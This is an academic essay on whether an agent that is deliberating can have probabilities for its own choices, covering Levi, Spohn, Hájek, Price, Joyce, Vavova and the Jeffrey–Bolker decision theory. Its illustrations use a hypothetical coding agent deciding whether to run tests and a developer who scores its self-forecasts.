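Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims. Under the weak thesis, an agent that is choosing among options doesn't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. Under the strong thesis, it doesn't give them any probabilities at all. A coding agent that gives a probability of 0.3 to testing its code, while still deciding whether to do so, satisfies the weak thesis but violates the strong one.

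Levi thinks the weak thesis needs more careful wording. The agent can be certain that it will either test or skip, since that doesn't settle which. Also, an outcome can have probability 0 and still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads never settles at one half is 0, but nothing rules it out. In his version, the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that the option is consistent with everything it is certain of.

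Many philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey, accept some version of the weak thesis, though Jeffrey's own decision theory assigns probabilities to acts. The weak thesis would be little problem for the developer, because she could still score any answer between 0 and 1. She would have nothing to measure only if the strong thesis were true.

Rabinowicz also describes a weaker reading of the strong thesis, in which the part of the mind that forms beliefs may keep its prediction, but the part that chooses can't use it. The philosopher Howard Sobel told him that when someone interrupts our deliberation to ask what we will do, we can turn to that question and find that we already have an opinion. Sobel thought that only someone trying to save a theory would claim the question had created the opinion. If he is right, the developer can get a genuine forecast by interrupting the system's deliberation.

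### Are act probabilities any use in choosing?

Besides his betting argument, Spohn has a simpler one. The coding agent compares 6 for testing with 10 for skipping, and it skips. It would skip whether its credence in testing were 0.1 or 0.9. Decision models are supposed to contain the beliefs and desires that show up in an agent's choices and preferences, and these probabilities don't. Spohn concludes that the models should leave out act probabilities.

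White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* supports the premise with the example of someone who is wondering whether to get out of bed and judges that she will probably stay there. If she took this prediction as a reason to get up, she would become more likely to get up, and the reason would disappear. The prediction is not a reason to stay either, because she regards the choice as hers and can overturn the prediction.

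Hájek disputes the premise that an agent's probabilities for its own acts play no role in its choices. Jeffrey's formula for the value of an act, read literally, uses the act's probability, and some theories of games assume that every player knows the probabilities of everyone's acts, including her own. Hájek also thinks that even if the premise were true, it wouldn't follow that a deliberating agent lacks these probabilities. He borrows an analogy from Edward Elliott. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, how much an agent likes events outside its control has no effect on its choices, yet people still prefer some of those events to others.

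Rabinowicz sees no reason for the credence to disappear when deliberation starts. Suppose the coding agent looked at its record in the morning and put the probability of testing at 0.3. When it starts deliberating in the afternoon, it still has the record and remembers the estimate, and starting to deliberate isn't evidence against either. Even if the estimate were useless, the agent would have no reason to discard it unless it did some harm. Rabinowicz thinks it may help, because an agent can save effort by not thinking hard about an option that looks unattractive and that it is unlikely to choose. Spohn replied that this treats decision theory as a theory of how deliberation unfolds, which in his view is a different subject.

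Spohn's reply is reasonable as a defence of his models, but the developer wants to know about the agent, and she can learn from a belief that the agent doesn't use in choosing. Price has more recently suggested that a deliberating agent does have credences about its choice, but that they are "muted" and don't guide the decision. Hájek counts this as a retreat from the strong thesis, because it grants that the agent has credences about its choice.

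A scoring rule may not be able to elicit a muted credence, which might otherwise suit the developer because it wouldn't influence the act. To find the report with the highest expected score, the agent has to use its credence to calculate expected values, which Levi rules out during deliberation. The developer would have to rely on the agent to report the credence with no reward for accuracy.

Spohn's argument also applies only to the present choice. In White's example, a man deciding whether to phone his mother expects that he will say something cruel if he calls. He could avoid saying it, but the prediction is still relevant to whether he should call. Similarly, a coding agent deciding whether to start a risky rewrite has good reason to consider how likely it is to test the result.

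### Would a rational agent have anything left to rule out?

Levi's argument concerns principles of rational choice, such as maximising expected value. An option is *admissible* if these principles permit it and inadmissible otherwise. For the coding agent, skipping is admissible and testing isn't.

Levi argues that if the agent has probabilities for both options, it must be certain that it will choose an admissible one, and so that it won't test. By the weak thesis, an act that the agent is certain it won't perform isn't among its options. Skipping would then be its only option, and the principle would have nothing to exclude. Levi thinks principles of choice must sometimes exclude something, so he gives up the assumption that the agent has probabilities for its options.

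He supports the step about certainty with his betting argument, so that support depends on equating credences with betting rates. When Hájek restates the argument without bets, the claim that the agent must be certain of choosing rationally needs other support.

Hájek thinks an agent that is still deciding need not be certain that it will choose rationally. Whether it will is a question of fact, and its evidence rarely excludes all doubt. It might also fail to choose at all. If the coding agent is 95% sure that it will do what is best, and knows that skipping is best, it has a credence of 0.05 in testing. Both acts remain possible, and the principle of doing what is best still rules out testing.

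An agent that is certain it will choose the best act may not yet know which act that is. Suppose the coding agent has to estimate how long the test suite will take before it can compare its options. It could be certain that it will choose the better option and have a credence of 0.3 that testing is the better option. Levi might answer that an ideally rational agent sees at once which option is best. But as Hájek points out, such an agent doesn't deliberate, so deliberation can't be what removes its credences.

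The argument also depends on what counts as an option. Hájek imagines a restaurant that serves shots of petrol as well as wine. A diner who is certain he won't order the petrol is still able to, and a principle of choice can still forbid it. In Levi's sense, the petrol isn't available because the diner has already ruled it out. Rabinowicz suggests a less controversial rule, under which an act stops being an option only if the agent believes it wouldn't perform the act even after considering it. Under this rule, running the tests is still an option for a coding agent that is certain it will skip them only because it expects never to think about them.

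Ties are another gap in the argument. If testing and skipping are both worth 10, both are admissible, so the principle excludes nothing whether or not the agent has credences. Hájek adds that an agent could settle the tie with a coin it knows to be fair, and that it should then have a credence of ½ in each act. Levi's argument is most convincing for an agent that knows which act is best and has no doubt that it will do it, but the developer would only have got a forecast of 0 or 1 from that agent anyway.

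### What evidence does an agent have about its own choice?

Price starts from Ramsey's 1929 remark that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency." Other people, and the agent itself later on, can treat the agent's choice as a sign of what has already happened. But while the agent is making the choice, it affects only what the agent expects of the future. Price concludes that from the agent's own point of view there is no evidence about how it will choose. If credences should reflect evidence, the agent shouldn't have a credence about its choice.

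Hájek replies that an agent usually has more evidence than anyone else. It can consult its past choices, as an observer would, and may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. It would be strange if this extra evidence left it unable to have a credence when observers can have one. He also denies that a lack of evidence rules out a credence. Someone in the middle of a maze, with no reason to favour left or right, could reasonably start with a probability of ½ for each.

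Price makes a related argument that the deliberating agent's authority over its act overrides any prediction of it. Hájek thinks that if the agent has this authority, it is the observers, not the agent, who should hesitate to assign the act a probability.

A developer can set up a case where these views disagree. She restarts the coding agent 1,000 times from the text just before its choice, finds that it tests in 300 runs, and gives this figure to a new run. Under the Principal Principle, a credence in an event should match the event's known chance. Hájek thinks this applies to an agent's own choice, so if the new run takes 0.3 to be its chance of testing, its credence should also be 0.3. On Price's view, the figure is evidence for the developer but not for the new run. The earlier runs hadn't seen the figure, though, and seeing it may change the chance.

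### Beliefs that supply their own evidence

Joyce agrees with Price that a deliberating agent has an unusual relation to evidence about its act, but he draws the opposite conclusion about credences. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he argues that an agent that considers itself free believes that deciding to test would make it test and deciding to skip would make it skip. All its evidence about the act therefore comes through evidence about its decision.

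Joyce says that beliefs about one's own decision can be self-fulfilling. An agent's confidence that it is deciding to test is part of deciding to test, so the belief provides the evidence for its own truth. During deliberation, the agent's confidence in "I decide to test" rises and falls with how good testing looks compared with skipping. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain of one decision. At every stage, the agent's confidence responds to its preferences and is also supported by evidence.

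In a later paper Joyce concludes that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, a freedom he calls *evidential autonomy*. In the 1,000 runs, ignoring the record can lead to accurate predictions rather than wishful thinking. If each run makes its decision, reports it with certainty and then carries it out, 300 runs report 1 and test, 700 report 0 and skip, and every run gets a perfect Brier score of 0. If they all relied on the record and reported 0.3, they would average −0.21.

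This works only if the agent does what it decides. Suppose that when it decides to test, it follows through in only 80% of runs. Reporting a probability of 1 in those runs then scores −0.20 on average, while reporting 0.8 scores −0.16. Evidence about past lapses is useful again, because it helps the agent estimate how often it follows through on a decision.

Joyce thinks act probabilities help explain how a decision comes about, and that an agent that couldn't have beliefs about its decisions couldn't decide deliberately. But he doesn't think these probabilities can justify a choice, and he considers "I am likely to test, so I should test" a fallacy.

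Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi are much closer than they appear. Joyce treats an intention as partly a belief about what one will do. For Ramsey, an intention isn't a belief, but forming one gives the agent evidence that can lead to a belief. Levi would hardly deny that agents form intentions, and Joyce accepts that ordinary evidence needn't govern those intentions. This is a plausible account of their dispute, but it fits Hájek and Rabinowicz less well, because they think an agent's ordinary evidence about itself, such as its record, can support a credence about what it will do while it deliberates.

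### What happens if the credence disappears?

Hájek calls the strong thesis DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", and much of his case against it concerns how such a gap would affect the agent's other beliefs. On the standard Bayesian view, an agent revises its credences by *conditionalisation*. When it learns some evidence, its new credence in any proposition is its old credence in that proposition given the evidence. If the strong thesis is true, an agent's credence of 0.3 that it will test disappears when it starts deliberating, and a credence near 0 or 1 appears when it finishes. Hájek points out that neither change is conditionalisation.

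The thesis also conflicts with the *Reflection Principle*, which requires your present credence to equal the average of the credences you expect to have later. Suppose at noon the coding agent has a credence of 0.3 that it will test, and knows it will be deliberating about whether to test at five. If it will have no credence at five, there is nothing to average, so by this principle it shouldn't have a credence at noon either. Levi, who allows credences about later choices, would have to reject or restrict the principle.

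The gap also spreads to anything correlated with the act. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance of a broken program tomorrow if it runs the tests and a 30% chance if it skips them. If its overall credence in a broken program is 20%, its credence in testing follows:

(0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.4

An agent that has no credence about whether it will test therefore can't have one about whether the program is broken. Rabinowicz notes that Spohn and Levi accept this consequence. He also shows that the conditional probabilities the strong thesis allows can be enough to fix the unconditional probability it forbids. Suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.1 that it tests given that the program is broken, and 0.475 given that it is sound. Together with the 5% and the 30%, these give two equations whose only solution is again 0.4 for testing and 0.2 for a broken program. A defender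 of the strong thesis has to deny that a deliberating agent can have all four conditional credences.

Hájek extends the problem to credences about other agents' choices. If he believes that his twin will choose whatever he chooses, he can't have a credence about his twin's choice while he is making his own. Two runs of one model on the same text could be in this position. Hájek also considers someone who knows a great deal about two agents' decisions and knows that he is one of them, but not which. This person would have to avoid having credences about either agent's choice to be sure of obeying the strong thesis.

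The developer can live with exceptions to conditionalisation and Reflection, which are rules for idealised agents. The spread of the gap is a more serious objection for her, because it would stop the agent from having beliefs she has ordinary reasons to ask about, such as whether the program will work tomorrow. This objection also suggests an indirect way to look for an act probability. If the agent answers questions about the program while it deliberates, and its answers consistently imply a probability of 0.4 for testing, it becomes harder to claim that the agent has no such credence. But scoring those answers would give the agent a new reason to affect whether the program works.

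### Is the gap only an update in progress?

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that gaps like these are common and harmless. In their example, a detective named Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she *is* 75% confident, but she hasn't reached a new figure. Her credence is suspended while she updates, like a flight's arrival time while the tiles on an airport board are turning.

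Hájek's objections then apply to Marple too. She loses her old credence and later forms a new one. If she knew before lunch that she would spend the afternoon thinking, applying Reflection literally would have left her without a credence in the morning. If she thinks a guilty butler would strike again, her credence about a second crime is suspended too. Nobody concludes that detectives shouldn't think, so Liu and Price blame an overly literal reading of the rules.

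This reply works well against the objections from conditionalisation and Reflection. It gives less support to the strong thesis, because someone could interrupt Marple and ask for her best estimate. She might say 80%, and one could score such answers over many cases. Liu and Price concede that a model of Marple could keep the 75% and mark it as provisional. They regard whether to call that a credence as a question of terminology.

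Their deeper argument uses an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your own mind. Moran calls this *transparency*, because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the world. He thinks the same is true of acts, so if someone asks what you are going to do now, you think about what to do.

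Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest house. Each morning the owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. His first answer is an order and his second is a forecast, so she can fairly complain when his forecasts keep failing. One day she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast *today*. With the second question she is only asking him again to decide, so he can't treat it as a request for a forecast.

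On this account, the guest can know what he will have for breakfast, but he learns it by deciding, which takes the place of studying himself as he would a stranger. Liu and Price think this explains evidential autonomy better than self-fulfilment does. They imagine a coin with "This side has come up" written on each side. The sentence showing after a toss is always true, but people can still have evidence about the toss beforehand.

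Liu and Price limit their conclusion to agents in a particular sense, as beings that take responsibility for their decisions. If the guest carries a phone that predicts his breakfasts from his past orders, the phone can predict his order while he is still choosing. One could call the guest and phone together an agent, and that agent would have a probability for its act. Liu and Price don't object, as long as everyone is clear about the terms. For the developer, the choice of terms matters less than whether the coding agent contains something that predicts its actions. If it does, she can score those predictions.

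### When deciding to act isn't enough

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek's examples, such as choosing between red and white wine, are too easy. She takes a harder case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which someone is considering running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. It is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do the training if she believes, based on her record, that she will probably fail, but if she believes that she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence.

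Vavova compares her with a second runner, who would certainly do the training but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But nobody can decide to win a lottery, whereas the first runner can decide to keep up her training. If she treats her effort as a matter of luck, she makes a mistake that may cause her to fail.

Her record still matters, because a longtime smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try without any support and fail for that reason. So Vavova holds that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't eliminate it. The agent has credences about whether she will succeed, but they play a different role in her thinking than in the bookmaker's.

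Vavova sketches two ways to make this precise. The runner might accept that her objective chance of success is 30% and still be more than 30% confident that she will succeed, which violates the Principal Principle. Or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds, and so be less sure that 30% is the right figure.

Scoring favours the second proposal. If people in the runner's position succeed 30% of the time, a forecast of 0.5 averages −0.25 and a forecast of 0.3 averages −0.21. Extra confidence improves her score only if it reflects something missing from the record, such as a new coach. Vavova's point applies more to some of the coding agent's forecasts than to others. Running the tests is like ordering wine, since deciding to do it is nearly enough. Fixing a difficult bug is more like finishing the marathon, since the agent can decide to do it and still fail.

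### Before, during and after the decision

The positions differ most about a forecast that the developer requests while the agent is deliberating. The table shows what an answer at each stage would be based on under each position.

| | Before deliberation | During deliberation | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levi | Ordinary evidence, as about another agent | No credence that can guide a bet or a choice | The decision |
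| Liu and Price | Ordinary evidence | None, unless "credence" includes a stored estimate or a separate predictor | The decision |
| Joyce | Ordinary evidence | A changing credence that reflects the decision as it forms | The decision |
| Hájek and Rabinowicz | Ordinary evidence | The agent's record and its present inclinations | The decision, with allowance for slips |
| Vavova | The record | The record, used differently because the act is up to the agent | The resolution, with allowance for difficulty |

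If the developer asks before the agent starts deliberating, everyone in the table allows the agent a credence about its act. She still has to stop the forecast and the score from influencing the later choice. If she asks after the decision, the agent can report what it has decided, and her score measures how reliably it follows through. Levi has no objection to that, because he thinks the choice itself is the only thing the agent cannot predict.

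If she asks during deliberation, the question may prompt the agent to make up its mind. It can then get a perfect Brier score by reporting a probability of 0 that it will run the tests and then skipping them. It can work this out without having a probability for its act, so a perfect score at this stage is not evidence that the agent had a credence before she asked.

The developer would learn more from intermediate answers. Suppose that over many tasks the agent, while still undecided, answers 0.2 on some and 0.7 on others, and later tests in about 20% of the first group and 70% of the second. Hájek and Rabinowicz could say that it was reporting credences based on its record and inclinations, and Joyce could say that it was reporting half-formed decisions. Liu and Price could say that it contained a predictor like the phone. The answers would be equally useful to the developer under all three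 interpretations.

With a language model, she can also ask a second run instead of the one that is deciding. The second run isn't making the choice, so even Levi can allow it a credence about what the first run will choose. But suppose she also asks the second run to make the same choice, and it expects both runs to choose alike. It is then in the position of Hájek's twin, and by the strong thesis it has no credence about the first run's choice either.

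## How does Jeffrey's theory give probabilities to acts without bets?

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey set out a decision theory in which an agent has probabilities for its own acts and nobody has to offer it a bet. The probabilities come from how welcome the agent would find news, including news about what it is going to do. Suppose the coding agent values the news that it will run the tests (A) at 6, the news that it will skip them (B) at 10, and the news that it will do one or the other at 9. Under Jeffrey's theory, its credence that it will skip them is then 3/4.

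Jeffrey's theory is a good answer to anyone who thinks act probabilities are meaningless without bets. It is less useful to a developer who wants a single probability to score, because the same preferences can often fit several probabilities.

### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

In Savage's theory, an agent has credences about states of the world and desires about outcomes. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. The agent has no credence about which act it will perform, because the theory doesn't assign probabilities to acts.

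Savage derives an agent's credences by assuming that it has preferences among all acts, including every way of assigning outcomes to states. Herrmann (2023) points out in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* that just ten states and ten outcomes give ten billion of these acts. Many of them are effectively bets, such as "a prize if it rains and nothing if it doesn't".

Other gambles are very strange, such as Jeffrey's example of one that brings thermonuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. To take this gamble seriously, an agent would have to believe bizarre things about whoever was offering it and about what causes wars. The agent's answer would then reflect those new beliefs instead of the ones it started with. Bets on one's own acts have a similar problem, because offering the bet can change the credence it was supposed to measure.

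Jeffrey treats Savage's states, consequences and acts all as propositions, such as "It will rain", "the program will break" and "I will run the tests". The agent has both a probability and a desirability for each. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true if it chooses. The agent also has probabilities and desirabilities for propositions built from these with "not", "and" and "or", but it never has to imagine a coin toss deciding whether there is a war.

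### From desirability to probability

A proposition's desirability is how welcome the news would be that it is true. If X and Y can't both be true, Jeffrey's formula for "X or Y" is:

des(X or Y) = [P(X) × des(X) + P(Y) × des(Y)] ÷ [P(X) + P(Y)]

This is an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by probability. The coding agent is certain to do exactly one of A and B, so P(A) + P(B) = 1 and the formula becomes:

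9 = 6 × (1 − P(B)) + 10 × P(B)

P(B) = (9 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6) = 3/4

We can also compare each piece of news with the 9 that the agent expects now. Learning that it will skip the tests would be a gain of 1, and learning that it will run them would be a loss of 3. The gain and loss must balance on average, so skipping the tests must be three times as likely as running them.

The method works because the agent's own credences, rather than fixed odds, determine how much each possibility counts towards the value of an "or" proposition. Herrmann would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather next week, yet he would rather hear "war or fine weather" than "war or a billion dollars". Suppose war has a probability of 0.01 and a desirability of −1,000, fine weather has 0.5 and 1, and the billion dollars has one in a million and 100. "War or fine weather" is then worth about −18.6, because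 it probably means fine weather. "War or a billion dollars" is worth about −999.9, because it almost certainly means war. The agent's preferences among such propositions therefore contain information about its credences.

The numbers 6, 9 and 10 must also be derived from the agent's preferences. Ranking B above "A or B" and "A or B" above A shows only that P(B) is between 0 and 1. More precise values require comparisons among many more propositions. Suppose X and Y are incompatible and equally unwelcome pieces of news, and Z is good news incompatible with both. If "X or Z" is exactly as welcome as "Y or Z", then X and Y must be equally probable. If Y were more probable than X, it would lower the average for "Y or Z" more than X lowers the average for "X or Z".

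The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 that if a ranking of propositions meets certain conditions, at least one pair of probability and desirability functions fits it and obeys Jeffrey's formula. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. "X or Y" must rank between X and Y, or level with them if they are level with each other. The test for equal probability must give the same result whichever Z one uses. There must also be no smallest propositions, so that the agent can always divide a possibility into finer ones.

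These tests don't require paying the agent, so there is no forcing. But the developer can't observe a preference for "A or B" the way she can observe someone buying a ticket, since "A or B" will be true whatever the agent does. She would have to ask the agent how welcome the news would be, and it can misreport a desirability of 9 as easily as a probability of 0.75. Rewarding it for accurate answers would bring back the problems of scoring.

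### An agent that is sure to do what is best

Suppose the agent is certain that it will do whichever act has the higher desirability, and it already knows that this is B. The news that it will do "A or B" is then exactly as welcome as the news that it will do B, so it is worth 10 instead of 9. The formula gives:

P(B) = (10 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6) = 1

So the collapse that Levi found in betting rates also occurs in a theory without bets, and Jeffrey accepted this. In one of his examples, a guest prefers to bring red wine to dinner. Jeffrey says the probability of red would be 1 if the choice were entirely in the guest's power.

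The collapse doesn't occur if the agent still expects to learn something relevant because, as Jeffrey noted in 1977, its preferences may change before it acts. For example, suppose the coding agent has asked a reviewer whether its latest change is risky. Half of such changes are risky, and the reviewer replies in time on half of all tasks, whether or not the change is risky. The agent will run the tests if it hears that the change is risky, and skip them otherwise.

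| Situation | Probability | What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, and the reviewer replies | 1/4 | Tests | 6 |
| Risky, and the reviewer doesn't reply | 1/4 | Skips | 5 |
| Safe | 1/2 | Skips | 12.5 |

The news that the agent will test is worth 6. The news that it will skip is worth (¼ × 5 + ½ × 12.5) ÷ ¾ = 10. Its overall expectation is 9, and its credence that it will skip is 3/4. Once the reply arrives or the deadline passes, that credence becomes 0 or 1. Herrmann concedes to Levi that an agent's credence in its own act is always 0 or 1 at the last moment, when the agent has taken everything into account.

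The 6 in this example is low partly because testing is a sign that the change is risky. Jeffrey originally advised agents to choose the act with the highest desirability, and causal decision theorists object that this treats signs of good outcomes as if they were causes. Joyce (2000) agrees in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, but argues that every decision theory, including causal decision theory, needs Jeffrey's account of rational belief and desire. A developer can likewise accept Jeffrey's act probabilities without accepting his original advice about how to choose.

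### Two probabilities for the same preferences

The agent's preferences may not determine whether its credence is 3/4. To see why, measure each desirability from the 9 that the agent assigns to "A or B". A is then worth −3, B is worth 1, and "A or B" is worth 0. For a suitable number *c*, one can replace the agent's probabilities and desirabilities with new ones:

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + *c* × des(X))

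des′(X) = des(X) × (1 + *c*) ÷ (1 + *c* × des(X))

With *c* = 0.2, the results are:

| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (test) | 0.25 | −3 | 0.10 | −9 |
| B (skip) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new numbers also satisfy Jeffrey's formula, since 0.10 × (−9) + 0.90 × 1 = 0. The ranking of propositions stays the same, because a higher old desirability always gives a higher new one. An observer who knew all the agent's preferences couldn't tell whether the agent was 75% confident of skipping the tests and mildly averse to running them, or 90% confident and strongly averse.

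Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all the changes of this kind. Herrmann gives its general form, in which the new desirability is (*a* × des + *b*) ÷ (*c* × des + *d*), and the new probability is the old one multiplied by *c* × des + *d*. The numbers must satisfy *ad* − *bc* > 0, the new probabilities must add up to 1, and every proposition the agent considers possible must keep a positive probability. If *c* is zero, only the zero point and unit of desirability change, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit; otherwise, the probabilities change too.

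In the version that Joyce uses, with desirability measured from the agent's overall expectation, 1 + *c* × des(X) must stay above some fixed positive number for every X. When *c* is 0.2, this means that nothing can have a desirability as low as −5, or 4 on the original scale. The amount of freedom therefore depends on how good and how bad things can get for the agent:

| Range of desirabilities, measured from 9 | Values of P(B) that fit the preferences |
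|---|---|
| −5 to 5 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.675 to 0.825 |
| −100 to 100 | 0.7425 to 0.7575 |
| Unlimited in both directions | 0.75 only |

The preferences fix the probability only if the range is unlimited in both directions. Without a lower limit, *c* can't be positive, and without an upper limit, it can't be negative. Joyce thinks rational agents shouldn't have unlimited desires. One of his reasons is the St Petersburg paradox, in which a game whose prizes keep doubling is worth more than any finite amount, even though a large prize is very unlikely.

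This ambiguity could mislead a developer who scored probabilities inferred from preferences. Suppose the agent skips the tests on 75% of tasks, and its preferences fit a probability of 0.75 or 0.9 equally well. A forecast of 0.75 has an average Brier score of −0.1875, and a forecast of 0.9 averages −0.21. If she happened to pick 0.9, she might conclude that the agent was overconfident, even though 0.75 describes its preferences just as well. But no permitted change alters a probability of 0 or 1, so she can still tell from the agent's preferences whether it is certain of what it will do.

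### Changing what an act is evidence for

In the forum post *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski illustrates the theorem with a picture he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow on a graph. The arrow's horizontal length is the proposition's probability and its height is probability times desirability, so its slope is the desirability. Laying the arrows for X and Y end to end gives the arrow for "X or Y", which is Jeffrey's formula. Rotating the whole picture changes every slope but keeps the slopes in the same order, as long as no arrow swings past the vertical.

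Demski's example has two paths and two equally probable worlds. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the right path is worth 0.5 and the left path −0.5. The left path is better on average, so the agent takes it. After a rotation of 30 degrees the agent still goes left, but going left is now evidence that it is in Right World. If all four combinations of path and world start out equally likely, the probability of Right World given that the agent goes left rises from 50% to about 75%.

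The coding agent's preferences could be ambiguous in the same way. They might fit both credences in which running the tests has no bearing on whether the program is broken and credences in which running them is evidence that it is. Demski calls the new correlation counterintuitive but accepts that it follows from Jeffrey's and Bolker's axioms. A commenter replies that the rotated probabilities contradict the belief of an agent who thinks the two worlds are equally likely whichever path it takes. That is a good reason to rule out those probabilities, but it relies on a belief in addition to the agent's preferences.

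### Adding comparisons of confidence

Joyce makes such beliefs part of the theory by having the agent rank propositions by confidence as well as by desirability. For example, suppose the agent doesn't care whether it rains tomorrow and has a credence of 0.8 that it will. Rain has a desirability of 0 when measured from the agent's overall expectation, so the transformation leaves its probability at 0.8. The probability of skipping the tests rises from 0.75 to 0.9, which makes skipping more probable than rain. If the agent says that it is more confident of rain than of skipping, it can't have a credence of 0.9 in skipping.

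This comparison alone allows any value below 0.8 that fits the preferences, but more comparisons narrow the range. The developer could describe a spinner numbered from 0 to 1, whose result the agent doesn't care about, and ask whether the agent is more confident that it will skip the tests or that the spinner will stop below some number. If the agent's answer switches when that number reaches 0.75, its credence that it will skip the tests is 0.75.

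Joyce relies on a theorem Villegas proved in 1964. The agent must be able to compare its confidence in any two propositions, and these comparisons must be transitive. A proposition that is certainly true must rank above one that is certainly false. If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, "X or Z" must rank above "Y or Z" exactly when X ranks above Y. If the ranking also meets a continuity condition and propositions can always be divided further, exactly one probability function fits it. Joyce also requires the confidence ranking to agree with the agent's preferences. If every probability function that fits the preferences makes X likelier than Y, the agent must be more confident of X.

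Some philosophers would object that this gives up on explaining belief in terms of choice. Joyce thinks that project was misguided. If preferences determined beliefs, an agent with mild desires could not hold some of the beliefs open to an agent with strong ones. The problem appears in the table of ranges, where the agent with the widest range of desirabilities has the most definite credence about skipping the tests. Joyce's counterexample is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire but could still think that some events were unlikely and that some were evidence for others.

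Joyce also denies that rival theories do better. Savage and others obtain a unique probability from preferences only by assuming that, for any two events, however good or bad, there are prospects whose outcomes are exactly as desirable when one event happens as when the other does. He finds this implausible for events at opposite ends of an agent's ranking.

The spinner seems to be the most practical part of the theory for the developer. It is an old way of asking for a probability, and Jeffrey's and Joyce's work explains what the answer would mean for an act the agent is still considering. The agent has no stake in where the spinner stops, so the question gives it no incentive to test or to skip. It also has no incentive to answer truthfully.

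### Acts with probability zero

A proposition's desirability is the average value of what might happen if it is true, weighted by conditional probabilities. The probability of an outcome S given an act A is usually defined as P(S and A) ÷ P(A). If the agent is certain it won't do A, this is 0 ÷ 0, so A's desirability is undefined.

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce, 1999) argues that this leads to odd results for an agent that knows what it will do. Once the coding agent is certain that it will skip the tests, B has the same desirability as "A or B", so becoming certain of its preferred act seems to have made it indifferent. Jeffrey replied by comparing the agent's situation before and after it made up its mind. The desirability of "A or B" was 9 before and is 10 afterwards, so the decision still counts as an improvement.

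Joyce accepts that reply but points out that it doesn't help the agent compare the acts it has rejected. Suppose the coding agent has a third option, running a few quick checks. A sound program is worth 13 to the agent and a broken one is worth 3. Running the full suite subtracts 6.5 from that value, and running the quick checks subtracts 4.

| Option | Chance of a broken program | Value |
|---|---|---|
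| Skip | 30% | 13 − 3 = 10 |
| Quick checks | 10% | 13 − 4 − 1 = 8 |
| Full suite | 5% | 13 − 6.5 − 0.5 = 6 |

An agent that is certain it will skip should still be able to rank the quick checks as its second choice. The usual definition doesn't allow this, because both alternatives have probability zero, which leaves the 10% and the 5% undefined.

The reviewer example has the same difficulty, though it is less obvious. If no reply arrives, the agent skips, presumably because skipping is then worth more on average. Skipping averages 8.75, and testing averages 7 if testing a safe change would be worth 8. But the agent is certain that it won't test without a reply, so Jeffrey's theory assigns no desirability to testing in that case, and the 7 used to justify skipping has to come from outside the theory.

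Joyce avoids this problem by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Mathematicians call such functions Rényi–Popper measures. They agree with the usual definition whenever the condition has a positive probability, and they can also have definite values when its probability is zero. The agent can then have a 10% credence that the program breaks given that the agent runs only the quick checks, even though its credence that it will do so is zero.

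Bolker's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to propositions that the agent considers possible. Joyce therefore proves a new theorem for an agent that can compare its confidence and its preferences under different suppositions. The theorem assumes that nothing changes when the agent supposes something it is already certain of, and that a supposition can change the agent's beliefs but not its basic desires. Given these and several other conditions, the conditional probabilities are unique.

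Herrmann objects to this kind of solution because he thinks a model of an agent should contain only things the agent considers possible. He would say that an act with probability zero isn't one of the agent's options. This avoids the undefined numbers, but an agent certain of skipping then has no second choice to report. Joyce's agent can explain its decision by comparing all three options, which seems closer to how people justify what they do. It could also use the comparison to choose another option if skipping unexpectedly became unavailable.

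### The five-and-ten problem

AI researchers have met the same difficulty in models of *embedded agents*, which are part of the environment they reason about. Herrmann takes the term from Demski and Garrabrant. An embedded agent may be able to study its own program well enough to work out what it will do. It then has to evaluate acts it knows it won't perform.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take five dollars or ten, and it evaluates each act with a logical "if … then" statement, which is true whenever the "if" part is false. Suppose it has concluded that it will take the five. Then "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, and so is "If I take the five, I get five." The agent takes the five because of these statements. Its prediction was correct, but it never learns what would have happened if it had taken the ten.

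Its forecast would also get a perfect Brier score. A developer who looked only at the score would conclude that the agent knows its own behaviour very well, and would miss the mistake about the alternative that caused that behaviour.

Conditional probabilities that don't depend on division are a better basis for the agent's reasoning than these "if … then" statements, but they don't guarantee that it reasons well. An agent could coherently be certain that it would get nothing if it took the ten, and as long as it never took the ten, it wouldn't learn from experience that it was wrong.

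Forced exploration deals with that by making the agent sometimes perform acts it would otherwise reject. Suppose a random device makes the coding agent run the full suite on 1% of tasks. Testing then always has a positive probability before the device operates, so the usual definition applies. The agent can also learn from what happens. If skipping is better by 4, the agent loses an average of 0.04 per task.

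Exploration can also mislead the agent, because it learns what happens when a random device makes it run the tests, which may differ from what happens when it decides to run them. For example, an agent that planned to test might have set aside time to fix whatever failed, while one that tested at random might have no time left. The evidence from exploration would then make testing look less useful than it is when the agent chooses it.

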